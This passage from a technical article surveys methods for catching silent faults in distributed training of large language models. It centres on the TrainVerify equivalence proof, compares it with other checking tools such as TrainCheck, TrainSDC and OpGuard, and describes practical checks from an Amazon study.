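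On a 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory, verifying a plan to train Llama 3 8B on 512 GPUs took 12 minutes. Verification took eight hours for Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs and nine hours for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 GPUs. These times are short compared with training runs that last weeks.

### Which faults the proof rules out

Lu and colleagues reproduced 14 real faults from three training frameworks, and TrainVerify rejected all 14 faulty plans, each within a minute. A successful proof rules out missing or unnecessary communication between GPUs, communication with the wrong group of GPUs, wrongly split operations, and wrong scaling of the loss or gradient norm. This covers the extra sum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also covers DeepSpeed's averaging of gradients before the last microbatch, as long as the graph represents the order of those operations correctly.

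The system also found new problems in nnScaler, the training framework it was built for. In one example program, nnScaler could split a text across GPUs without splitting the position table to match. Every piece of the text then started at the first position, much as each new token did in BERT's faulty cache code.

However, the proof assumes the original model is correct. If that model omits the division by √d_k or has relative attention switched off, the distributed plan reproduces the mistake and passes.

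TrainVerify also doesn't cover the GPU routines and communication libraries that carry out the plan, or hardware errors, which occur only after the plan is complete. It doesn't cover faults in local memory buffers either, including updates that reach only some of the weights. BLOOM's clipping fault is a borderline case because TrainVerify includes the gradient norm but treats the optimizer as a simple local update, so the graph might not contain the faulty code.

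SmolLM3's fault would pass for another reason. The two graphs are equivalent for all weights, including weights whose two halves are identical. Splitting the layer was mathematically correct, and the proof doesn't cover how the program chose the starting values.

Some programs depart from the original model on purpose. For example, a mixture-of-experts model may send tokens only to experts on nearby machines to reduce communication. A user can have TrainVerify replace this step with the exact version during verification, but the proof then doesn't cover the approximation used in training.

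TrainVerify needs a graph and a record of how each shard relates to its original tensor. nnScaler provides this information, but Megatron-LM doesn't provide it directly. Developers also have to describe new operations by hand. Rewriting 40 operations took Lu and colleagues 32 hours.

A faster method, Scalify, treats each shard as a unit instead of working through its elements. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports that Scalify checked large models within minutes on a six-core machine, but the tests used inference graphs, which have no backward pass or optimizer. The paper also states that TrainVerify takes days on Llama 3.1 405B, which is hard to reconcile with the eight hours that Lu and colleagues report for Llama 3 405B.

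Faults can also arise when two frameworks implement the same model differently. TrainVerify compares two plans from one framework, so it does not address these faults. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) extends equivalence checking to this problem.

### What each kind of check needs and misses

| Check | What it needs | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison within a tolerance (TTrace) | a trusted reference and an estimate of rounding | about a minute in the embedding case | errors as small as rounding; mistakes in the reference; faults that need many steps |
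| Exact comparison (OpGuard) | a comparable, repeatable run | a second run up to the first difference | faults that both runs share |
| Proof (TrainVerify) | graphs of the model and the plan | 0.2 to 9 hours before training | a wrong original model; starting values; GPU routines; hardware |
| Learned rules (TrainCheck) | correct example programs | typically under 2% added time, up to 11% | faults for which no example supplies a rule |
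| Repeated computation (TrainSDC) | the same calculation twice | 1.65% to 6.76% added time | faults in code; identical repeated errors |
| Learned detector (DEFault++) | thousands of labelled faulty and healthy runs | about 27,000 GPU-hours to build the benchmark | unfamiliar faults; cache faults during generation |
| Direct test, such as changing a later token | a suspicion about one property | usually seconds or minutes | everything else |

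Repeating a calculation would have caught none of the code or configuration faults in the list of cases, because a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer both times. Comparing results with a reference can expose errors in both code and hardware, but a reference is hard to obtain for a new design, and a test before training can't detect a GPU that becomes defective a month later.

Checking rules suits long training runs because it doesn't require a second run. Jiang and colleagues designed TrainCheck to catch errors where the program breaks a definite rule. They exclude poor choices, such as a badly set learning rate, because a run with one may follow every rule and still train a bad model.

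A learned detector is most useful when an engineer has no particular suspicion and needs help choosing a direct test.

The Amazon study by Wen and colleagues gives the best evidence of how these approaches perform on faults that were not planted deliberately. Of the 32 silent problems it reports, 29 were first found by checking individual parts against a reference, two by reading the code, and one by a whole training run. The order of the checks affected these counts, because some of the comparisons need no training and run early. But at least half of the silent problems were in runs that passed, so whole runs would have missed many of them in any order.

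Some of the most useful comparisons in that study are simple. Before loading a checkpoint, the program fills every weight with NaN, so any weight the loader skips is still NaN afterward. Before exporting a model, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. That step should change nothing, so the exported weights must equal the original ones exactly.

SmolLM3's fault would have passed almost every general check in the table, because only the starting values were wrong. TrainCheck can learn that two weights must be equal, but none of its rule templates requires them to differ.
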